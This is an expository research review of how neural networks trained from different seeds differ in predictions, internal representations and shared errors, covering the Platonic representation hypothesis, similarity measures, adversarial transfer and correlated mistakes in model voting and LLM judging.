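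The last phase began as the models developed induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may stabilise training, but the evidence is only that the two happened together. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found that other internal structure also developed similarly in four runs of a 3-million-weight model, each with a different seed.

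Separate runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest models ended about as similar as they began. Runs begin quite similar because untrained networks all give nearly the same probability to every token.

The similarity between runs also differed greatly from word to word, which the average doesn't show. Predictions of common words, and of function words such as "the" and "of", became similar across runs and stayed similar. Predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more, and predictions of rare tokens were less alike after training than before it. Rare words appear in few training examples, so the data do less to correct differences between runs.

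The seed has less effect on how well models learn grammar, which they can learn from very frequent patterns. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds in 3,264 combinations of training set-up and grammatical phenomenon. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and it was above 0.160 in only a tenth of the combinations.

### Why runs should converge, and where the reasons stop

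Training runs on the same data share a target. A language model's loss equals the unavoidable randomness of the text plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's. The loss is lowest only when the two distributions match, so models that fitted the true distribution perfectly would all compute the same probabilities.

Real models don't reach this minimum, and a small gap in loss allows a much larger difference in predictions. If two models are each within ε of the lowest possible loss, the probabilities they give to any set of next tokens differ by at most √(2ε) on average. This limit is 0.45 for ε = 0.1 and 0.10 for ε = 0.005. Reducing the limit to a tenth of its size requires a gap a hundred times smaller. The loss doesn't limit how much the models can differ on texts that never occur in the data.

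How much training runs differ also depends on the shape of the loss. The loss of a deep network can have many minima. When Jordan repeatedly trained a linear classifier whose loss had only one, its accuracy varied by less than 0.01 points between runs.

Separate runs might also learn similar functions because networks are biased towards simple ones. Randomly chosen weights produce some functions far more often than others, and the common ones are often simple. A simple function may need only a few neurons, which leaves many ways to set the remaining weights without changing the output much. Training that starts from random weights might therefore tend to find simple functions. But several simple functions can fit the same data, and the simplest may be a shortcut that fails on other data. Training can also weaken or remove the initial bias.

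The most exact argument concerns infinitely wide networks. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that, with suitably scaled weights, training such a network follows a fixed rule called the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = Σⱼ (∂f(x)/∂θⱼ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θⱼ),

where f is the network's output and θⱼ is one of its weights. It measures how much a training step that changes the output for x′ also changes the output for x. In a finite network, K depends on the seed and changes during training. In the infinite limit, it is the same for every seed and stays constant.

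Even then, the trained functions can differ, because each network starts with a different random function. Suppose the only training example is x₁, with a target of 1, and that K(x₁, x₁) = 2 and K(x, x₁) = 1. Training then moves the output for x half as far as the output for x₁. If two networks start at 0 on x₁ but at 0.3 and −0.3 on x, both will reach 1 on x₁, and they will end at 0.8 and 0.2 on x. The limit also leaves out much of what real networks do, because an infinitely wide network of this kind hardly changes its internal representations as it learns.

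### How long training remembers its starting point

Even when training reaches a perfect fit, the function a model learns can depend on its starting weights. Suppose a model with two weights outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, and the correct output is their common value. Any weights that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.3, 0.7). For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first trained model outputs 0.7 and the second outputs 0.3.

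Adding weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, shrinks the difference at every step, and both runs end near (0.5, 0.5). Each step multiplies the difference by about 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With λ = 0.01 and an average learning rate of 0.005, about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the starting difference is left after 100,000 steps.

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested how much real networks still depend on their starting weights after training. They trained a nine-layer classifier on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of 25 sizes, with ten seeds for each. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, every size led to at least 99.5% accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on test images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the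 largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference.

Other training methods erased most of this memory. With Adam, the gap between the best and worst starting sizes was 4.3 points instead of 26.5. Plain gradient descent with a ten times higher learning rate and strong weight decay reduced it to 0.3 points. A well-tuned standard recipe reduced it to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy. Smaller batches also weakened the memory because they make each step noisier. How long the memory lasts therefore depends on the total strength of these effects over all the steps, which the number of passes through the data measures poorly.

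Das and colleagues varied the size of the starting weights and compared accuracy, which does not measure whether two networks give the same outputs. A trained network can still depend on the exact values of its starting weights even when their size has no lasting effect, as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes showed.

### Equal scores, different rules

In the two-weight model, the data cannot determine whether the output should follow x₁ or x₂. This problem is usually called underspecification, a term from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A learning problem is underspecified if the training data and test score don't determine which of many equally good functions the network will learn. More test questions of the same kind don't help, because all of these functions answer them equally well.

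In the best-known example, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test questions, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

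A model that only checks whether both sentences contain the same words gets every such pair wrong. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that some of the 100 models used something close to this shortcut, while others used sentence structure, and that the two groups lay in separate basins of the loss. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a new output layer and the random batches of training data.

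Differences between seeds also grow on unfamiliar images. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. The second figure is still small, so unfamiliar inputs don't always produce a spread like BERT's. BERT's was extreme because McCoy and colleagues chose questions on which the two rules give opposite answers.

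Whether a model acquires an ability can also depend on the seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) argues that, near the size at which an ability usually appears, some runs acquire it and others don't. If two of ten runs succeed at one size and eight of ten at the next, average performance jumps even though no single model has partly acquired the ability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied ten seeds at each of the five small Pythia sizes. Abilities appeared suddenly and at random times, when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needs. The overall loss, which averages over many tokens, can still fall smoothly during this process.

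### When the seed limits later learning

Equally good runs can differ in ways that appear only after further training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities. The statements contained only code names and relations, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", and no coordinates, so the networks had to learn the map from the relations. The runs differed only in starting weights and data order, and their final losses were within 5% of one another.

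Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network on a new task, giving the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the training examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test of generalisation mixed the two groups and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees. The networks' best accuracies during fine-tuning ranged from 7% to 50%. Always giving the most common angle would score 10%. Only 62 of the 278 networks exceeded 20.5%, which the researchers treated as evidence of generalisation, and only 15 reached 30%.

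The usual measurements were weak predictors of generalisation. On new questions within one group, the median network was 89% accurate. Pretraining loss explained about 17% of the variation in generalisation, and only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. Among 266 of the runs, compared at the point where each first reached the same loss, generalisation still ranged from 8% to 45%.

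When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variation in the results. The share was 90% in another set of seven networks, but they had chosen those seven to cover the full range, which raises the figure. Good scores did not come from the starting weights or the data order alone. When they combined the starting weights of ten runs with the data orders of the others, a run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or data order would do in a new combination.

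The researchers tested whether the networks' internal maps caused the difference by giving some networks each city's true coordinates as an extra internal signal. Generalisation rose from 17% to 90%. It stayed at 17% when the networks instead received scrambled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong location.

They then transferred a representation from one of the best networks, the teacher, to poor ones. If h(x) is the recipient's internal vector after the fifth of six layers and h*(x) is the teacher's, the transfer adds the penalty

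‖h(x) − h*(x)‖²

to the training loss, first on ordinary pretraining text and then throughout fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the recipients to match the teacher's next-token probabilities instead. The third recipient had never seen a statement that linked the two groups of cities, and its teacher was a network that had.

| What the recipient copied | Poor network 1 | Poor network 2 | Network without links between groups |
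|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| The teacher's next-token probabilities | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| The teacher's internal representation | 28% | 27% | 32% |

The two poor networks already predicted the same next token as the teacher 81% of the time. Training them to copy its probabilities raised this to 83% and 84% but didn't improve generalisation. The networks' outputs on familiar text were similar to the teacher's, but they still differed from it in how well they could learn something new.

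Even networks that compute the same function can learn differently, because training acts on the weights. Suppose a network computes a·b·x. It gives the same outputs with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small training step changes the output in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

The transfer experiments are good evidence that representations affect generalisation, but they don't show that a representation alone determines the result of ordinary fine-tuning. The recipients reached only about 30%, compared with 90% for networks given the true coordinates. Without the penalty during fine-tuning, one recipient peaked at 20% and fell back to 13%. Good results in ordinary fine-tuning also didn't identify the best teachers. Across 274 teachers, the recipient's score correlated at 0.70 with how well the teacher generalised when its own representation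 was held nearly fixed. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the correlation with the teacher's result in ordinary fine-tuning was −0.21. Yang and Park suggest that the result of ordinary fine-tuning also depends on how much it reshapes the representation, but they didn't find which property makes a representation good.

The main setting is small and artificial, and the replication in real language models is only partial. Yang and Park taught ten seeds each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M facts about invented people, such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. The models were then asked to name the country for people whose two facts they had never had to combine. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones.

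Transferring a representation from a deep layer of a stronger model raised the weakest 160-million-weight model from 22% to 40%. A control that held the weak model's own representation steady at the same layer gave 26%. In the larger models, transfer from deep layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings, while transfer from earlier layers added little. Nobody has shown whether seeds matter as much in models with billions of weights, where repeating pretraining even ten times is very expensive.

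## Do separately trained networks form the same internal representations?

A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers that its neurons produce at some layer. Yang and Park's networks had similar outputs on familiar text, but their representations differed enough to affect what they could learn next. Many researchers still think that capable networks learn to encode the world in similar ways, even if one learns from photographs and another from text. The evidence for this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

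### Comparing relations instead of neurons

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) explains that the hidden neurons of different networks have no natural correspondence, so two representations can't be compared number by number. Matching neurons can correct for differences in their order, but one network may use several neurons to represent what another represents with one, and a layer of 768 neurons can't be matched one-to-one with a layer of 4,096.

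Researchers therefore compare relations between inputs. They run the same n inputs through both networks and check whether inputs that are close together in one are also close together in the other. Let row i of the table X be the first network's vector for input i, minus its average vector, and let Y be the same for the second network. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then contain the inner product of every pair of inputs, which measures their similarity. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

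CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Each network gets a table of how similar its vectors are for every pair of inputs, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if either network's vectors are rotated or rescaled. The 2019 paper showed that CKA could reliably match the layers of networks trained from different starting weights, while an older measure, which is unaffected by any reversible linear change to the vectors, could not.

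The other common measure is the average share of nearest neighbours that two networks have in common. For each input, we list the k closest inputs according to each network and calculate the fraction that appears on both lists, then average this over all inputs. If the lists are unrelated, each neighbour on one has a k/(n − 1) chance of appearing on the other, where n is the number of inputs, so this is also the average overlap expected by chance. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, it is 10/999, or about 0.1 of the ten neighbours (1%).

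The two measures can disagree sharply. Suppose two networks encode each of six pictures as a single number:

| Network | Two cats | Two cars | Two trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 | 20 and 21 |
| B | 0 and 1 | 20 and 21 | 10 and 11 |

Every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the shared-neighbour score for k = 1 is 100%. CKA is only 0.25 because the pictures of cars and trees have swapped positions.

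### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training goals, data and types of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", meaning a representation of how likely events in the world are to occur together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either learn to represent the same world behind them.

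Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models by how closely they agreed on the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on many of 19 other visual tasks were more similar to one another than weak models were. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours tended to match those of the vision models.

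The highest score was only about 0.16. That is 16 times the chance level, but on average more than eight of the ten neighbours still differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences. They found only a very weak trend with the CKA similarity measure, which they considered too strict because it also depends on how a network relates very different things, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

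Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks than one that does a few. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one, and so should also get closer to each other. Finally, networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suppose this tendency grows with size. All three are reasons to expect fewer possible representations, but they don't guarantee that only one remains.

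Huh and colleagues did prove convergence for an idealised case. Some networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. If such a network has enough data and capacity, its vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant.

Suppose a and b each have a probability of 1% and occur together with a probability of 0.5%. The ratio is 0.005/0.0001 = 50, and its logarithm is 3.9. If every event has exactly one picture and one caption, the captions have the same probabilities as the pictures, so a network trained on either will learn the same similarities, up to the constant.

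Real pictures and captions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that words may not capture the experience of watching a solar eclipse, and that it's hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect representations of pictures and text to become only as similar as their shared information allows. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions increased the agreement between the representations.

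### How a network's size inflates the scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA of two networks after someone has randomly shuffled one network's inputs:

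average CKA = √(D₁·D₂) / (n − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in which the two networks' vectors vary. For 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.05 if both networks have 50 effective dimensions and 0.49 if both have 500. The chance level for ten shared neighbours is about 1% in both cases.

The other reason is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

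To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled the captions among the pictures many times, repeating the whole search over layers each time. They set a threshold τ at the score that only about 5% of these shuffles exceeded. If the original score s is above τ, the calibrated score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ); otherwise it is zero. For example, with a threshold of 0.30, an original score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

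Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For shared neighbours, the correlation with capability stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on the distances to those neighbours. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on which inputs are close to each other.

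Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration itself may have removed the CKA trend. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.40 and have a chance level of 0.10, while another pair has a chance level of 0.35. The threshold for the best match over all layers will be about 0.35, which reduces the score to 0.08. Calibrating the best-matching layers on their own would have given 0.33. The table shows how the calibration affected the correlation between CKA and model size in four families of language models.

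| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead always used the middle layer, or always the last, the trend kept its original sign after calibration in all four families. It is therefore unclear whether models agree more on the overall arrangement of inputs as they get larger. There is little evidence either way, with only three model sizes each for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. The shared-neighbour trend can also depend on such choices. For BLOOMZ's middle layer, it changed from 0.84 to −0.92 when Shi and colleagues normalised the vectors in another common way.

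### Agreement on categories but not on details

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are roughly the closest 1%, which is a coarse test. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million pictures and captions. The shared-neighbour score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but it stayed about the same when they counted the closest 1% instead of the closest ten.

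In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may match it with a car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make. Both models group cars together but arrange them differently within the group. Longer captions made the models' matches more similar only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions doesn't explain all of the difference.

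Shi and colleagues found that the size of the decline depends strongly on which networks are compared. When they increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the typical similarity score between a vision model and a language model fell by about 91%, from 0.091 to 0.0085. Their fitted trends imply a fall of about 58% for two different vision models, but only about 4% for two Pythia language models trained with different seeds. Separate training runs of the same model therefore share much finer structure than networks that learn from different kinds of data.

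Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether newer ones continued the original trend. The trend did not continue on tests of reasoning and knowledge, where models that outperformed the strongest one in the 2024 study were no more similar to the vision model than the earlier results would suggest for weaker models, and similarity seemed to level off. The trend partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense.

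*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the idea that only near neighbours agree. For each model, the study connected all 1,024 inputs with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links that two models' trees share. The paper treats this count as a measure of global structure because each tree joins all the inputs. Like the agreement in shared neighbours, the agreement between trees remained after calibration and generally rose with model size.

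They then gave less credit to links whose lengths differed between the models. Under a strict setting, where a 1% difference in length cut the credit by almost two thirds, the tree and neighbour scores both fell to less than 6% of their earlier values. Any stricter rule must lower the scores, but this one also weakened the trend with model size. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

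Their case for global convergence is weak, however, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared were of this kind. The remaining links, which join separate groups, agreed more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but this agreement showed no clear trend with model size.

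Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation of why networks agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them. They suppose that a network represents an object roughly as a sum of vectors for its attributes, so that "cat" might combine vectors for "animal", "furry" and "small". All networks would use the same attributes for each object, but each would give them its own directions and weights. Objects that share many attributes would then be close together in every capable network, but their exact distances would vary.

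To test this, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a dense vector as a combination of a few active features. These features often agreed better between vision and language models than the original vectors did. Subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the results also consistently improved agreement.

Agreement between language models and text-embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search, was also higher for common words. The pattern was consistent with an error proportional to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error. Random error shrinks at the same rate as a sample grows. The pattern also fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that seeds differ most on rare tokens. But this is a correlation, and frequency may not be the cause, because common words differ from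 rare ones in other ways too.

### Why untrained networks can look more alike

Some of the similarity between networks exists before they learn anything. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) tested 14 language models, and versions of the same models with random weights, on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA was 0.864 between two untrained models and 0.612 between two trained ones. Untrained models also scored higher on shared neighbours, with 0.592 compared with 0.435 for trained models.

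Chance cannot explain the untrained models' agreement. Usama and Chang used five neighbours per question, and with 800 questions, two models would share 0.6% of them by chance. The questions came from four tests with different formats, and networks that only separated the formats could already have a high CKA. But they would share only 2.5% of neighbours if each question's neighbours were drawn at random from the 200 questions in its test.

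A likely reason is that random layers roughly preserve the relations in their input. Multiplying vectors by a large random matrix changes the numbers but keeps the distances between them approximately in proportion. Two questions with many words in common can therefore stay close together in both networks without either network having learned what the words mean. Gröger and colleagues' calibration wouldn't remove this kind of agreement, because it disappears when the questions are shuffled, just as learned agreement does. To show that training made two networks similar, researchers also need to compare them with untrained ones.

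Usama and Chang conclude that training makes models less alike. Their averages support this, but trained networks may still have learned something in common. Two people who sort books by subject will agree less than two who sort them by colour, even though they know more about the books. The result also depends on the layer, since the trained models' CKA in the earlier layers was 0.875, slightly above the untrained average. The experiment doesn't test Huh and colleagues' main claim that trained models become more alike as they become more capable.

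### Similar representations and different answers

Two networks can encode an input identically and still give different answers. Suppose both represent loan applicants by their income and debt, and one applicant has an income of 3 and a debt of 2. The first network computes income minus debt, gets 1 and approves the loan. The second computes income minus twice the debt, gets −1 and refuses it. The CKA between their representations is still 1, because CKA compares only the representations, not what the next layer computes from them.

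Usama and Chang divided each language model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict from the activations whether the model would answer correctly. The similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, which suggests that models process questions similarly but compute answers differently. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper also reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

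Two models' representations were more similar on questions they answered differently (CKA 0.951) than on questions they answered the same way (0.906). This difference is weak evidence because the two groups contained different numbers of questions, which affects the CKA expected by chance. Models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), and shared neighbours showed the same pattern. In mathematics, however, they were less alike on hard problems (0.76) than on easy ones (0.89). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike, but they haven't tested this.

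Separately trained networks can represent the same information but hardly use it. A classifier trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answers were correct was 66% accurate on other models, slightly better than the 62.9% accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome. When Usama and Chang erased this information from the activations, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% in a test with more questions.

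Networks can also produce the same outputs from different internal representations. Rescaling some of a network's internal numbers, and adjusting the weights applied to them to compensate, changes the distances between the representations of different inputs but not the outputs. Shi and colleagues studied this in linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. Without weight decay, none of 500 pairs of runs met their criteria for similar CKA or shared neighbours, even with unlimited data, because each run's result still depended partly on its starting weights. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 training examples. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, however, all 96 pairs met the neighbour criterion even without weight decay.

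A more practical test joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a single trained linear layer. If the combined network works well, the later layers can use the other network's representation. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi did this with image classifiers and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Success shows that the information in the two networks is compatible, but because the linear layer must first learn to convert one representation into the other, it doesn't show that the original networks would have given the same answers.

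Even close agreement between networks does not show what they have learned to recognise. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance, such as those used to support the Platonic hypothesis, cannot determine this. If two networks group photographs of cows together, both may be responding to the animals, or both to the grass that usually surrounds them. If both are responding to the grass, they would still agree on ordinary photographs, but both might fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

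## Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

People often use one model to check another, or ask several models and take a vote. Both methods work only if the models fail on different questions. For example, if two classifiers both recognise cows by the grass, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistakes this causes.

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two of them are wrong together is

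3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%.

If they always fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong 10% of the time and the extra models add nothing.

Real models lie between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, whose errors have a correlation of ρ:

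P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, both are wrong on 1% of questions when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and on 4% when ρ is one third.

With three models, the correlation between each pair's errors doesn't determine how often a majority vote is wrong. Suppose every pair fails together on 4% of the questions. If all three pairs fail on the same questions, the majority is wrong on 4%. If each pair fails on different questions, the majority is wrong on 12%, which is worse than a single model.

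Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group of models fails together. Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them (5.2%), so no vote among the models could have got those problems right. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3%.

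The loss can also be expressed as the number of independent votes a group is worth, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) for n models with an average correlation of ρ. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

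### Perturbations that fool several classifiers

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that a perturbation made for one image classifier often causes others to make mistakes too, an effect called transfer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks trained on similar pictures use the same fragile clues, so a change that reverses those clues causes errors in all of them.

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested when perturbations made to fool some neural networks fail to fool others. They trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations to the images fooled new networks about as often as the networks they were made for, or slightly less often. Perturbations to the internal activations worked on the original networks but rarely on new ones.

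Suppose network A computes 2a + b from two internal numbers, a and b, and network B computes the same function but stores the numbers in the opposite order. Any change to the input picture affects both outputs equally, but adding 1 to the first stored number raises A's output by 2 and B's by 1.

Gupta and colleagues also analysed the case where B's internal vectors are a random rotation of A's. If the vectors have H entries, the internal change that most disrupts A typically affects B about 1/√H as much, or about 4% for 512 entries. It is equally likely to push B's output in the same direction as A's or the opposite one. Whether a perturbed picture transfers from A to B therefore depends on whether the networks compute similar functions, which they can do with different representations.

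*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), however, found that perturbations transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers. They transferred better between adversarially trained classifiers, even when the architectures differed. Adversarial training may therefore leave different networks with similar weaknesses. Perturbations may have transferred so well between Gupta and colleagues' networks because those networks shared an architecture and a training set.

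*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended on whether two detectors shared a basic network design, pretraining and training data. A detector that resists perturbations made for a very different one may still be easy to fool in other ways.

Neural networks share some weaknesses with other kinds of classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that classifiers using hand-designed descriptions of edges lost 17% to 59% of their accuracy on pictures altered to fool a neural network. This shows that both kinds of classifier made more errors, but not that they gave the same wrong answers.

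### How often language models agree on a wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The average was 42% for 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13% for random choices among the wrong options. It was 60% for 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

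On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for pairs of models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for pairs with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these factors. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was about 5 points higher on the Hugging Face questions and 13.5 points higher on HELM.

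Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead measured agreement on all questions and corrected it for chance, because accurate models often agree just by being right. Like Cohen's kappa (κ), their measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance.

Suppose two models are each 90% accurate on questions with ten options. If they are independent, both are right on 81% of questions. Both are wrong on 1%, but they choose the same wrong option on only about 0.1%, so chance agreement is 81.1%. If the models actually agree on 86% of questions, κ is 0.049/0.189, or 0.26. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probabilities that models give to each option, so two models that split 51/49 and 49/51 between the same two options count as nearly agreeing.

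They divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. The more accurate models made more similar errors on both sets of questions.

This similarity also affects models that grade other models. Goel and colleagues found that nine judges, grading 39 models, gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

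### What the chance correction leaves out

Both studies' chance levels assume that independent errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, but some wrong options are much more plausible than others. If 80% of erring models choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two, two independent models will choose the same wrong option on 66% of the questions they both get wrong, which is more than the 60% agreement on HELM.

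Models' errors can also be correlated because some questions are harder than others. Suppose that three models are always right on four fifths of a set of yes-or-no questions, and that each is wrong half the time, independently, on the rest. Each model has an error rate of 10%, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.44, solely because they find the same questions hard. The majority is still wrong on half of the hard questions, so voting leaves the error rate at 10%.

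Very different systems can fail on the same items because those items are hard. In a test of visual grouping, *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between whether Claude Opus 4.6 got an item right and the share of people who did.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) accounted for some wrong options being chosen more often than others. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to each question would coincide. This adjustment shows which pairs make unusually similar errors, but it also removes any mistake that nearly all the models share.

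Choosing models from different families reduces shared errors only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of 15 open models to detect whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but they accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% compared with 9.8%). With another type of classifier, pairs from different families shared slightly more errors than pairs from the same family. The benefit is small because, by the formula, lowering the correlation by 0.10 at error rates of 10% lowers the rate of shared errors by only 0.9 percentage points. Using a less accurate second model can easily cancel out that gain.

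Tieman and Markou had more success by choosing models whose answers to unrelated prompts had different structures. Majority votes by groups of five chosen this way were wrong about a tenth less often than votes by other equally capable groups.

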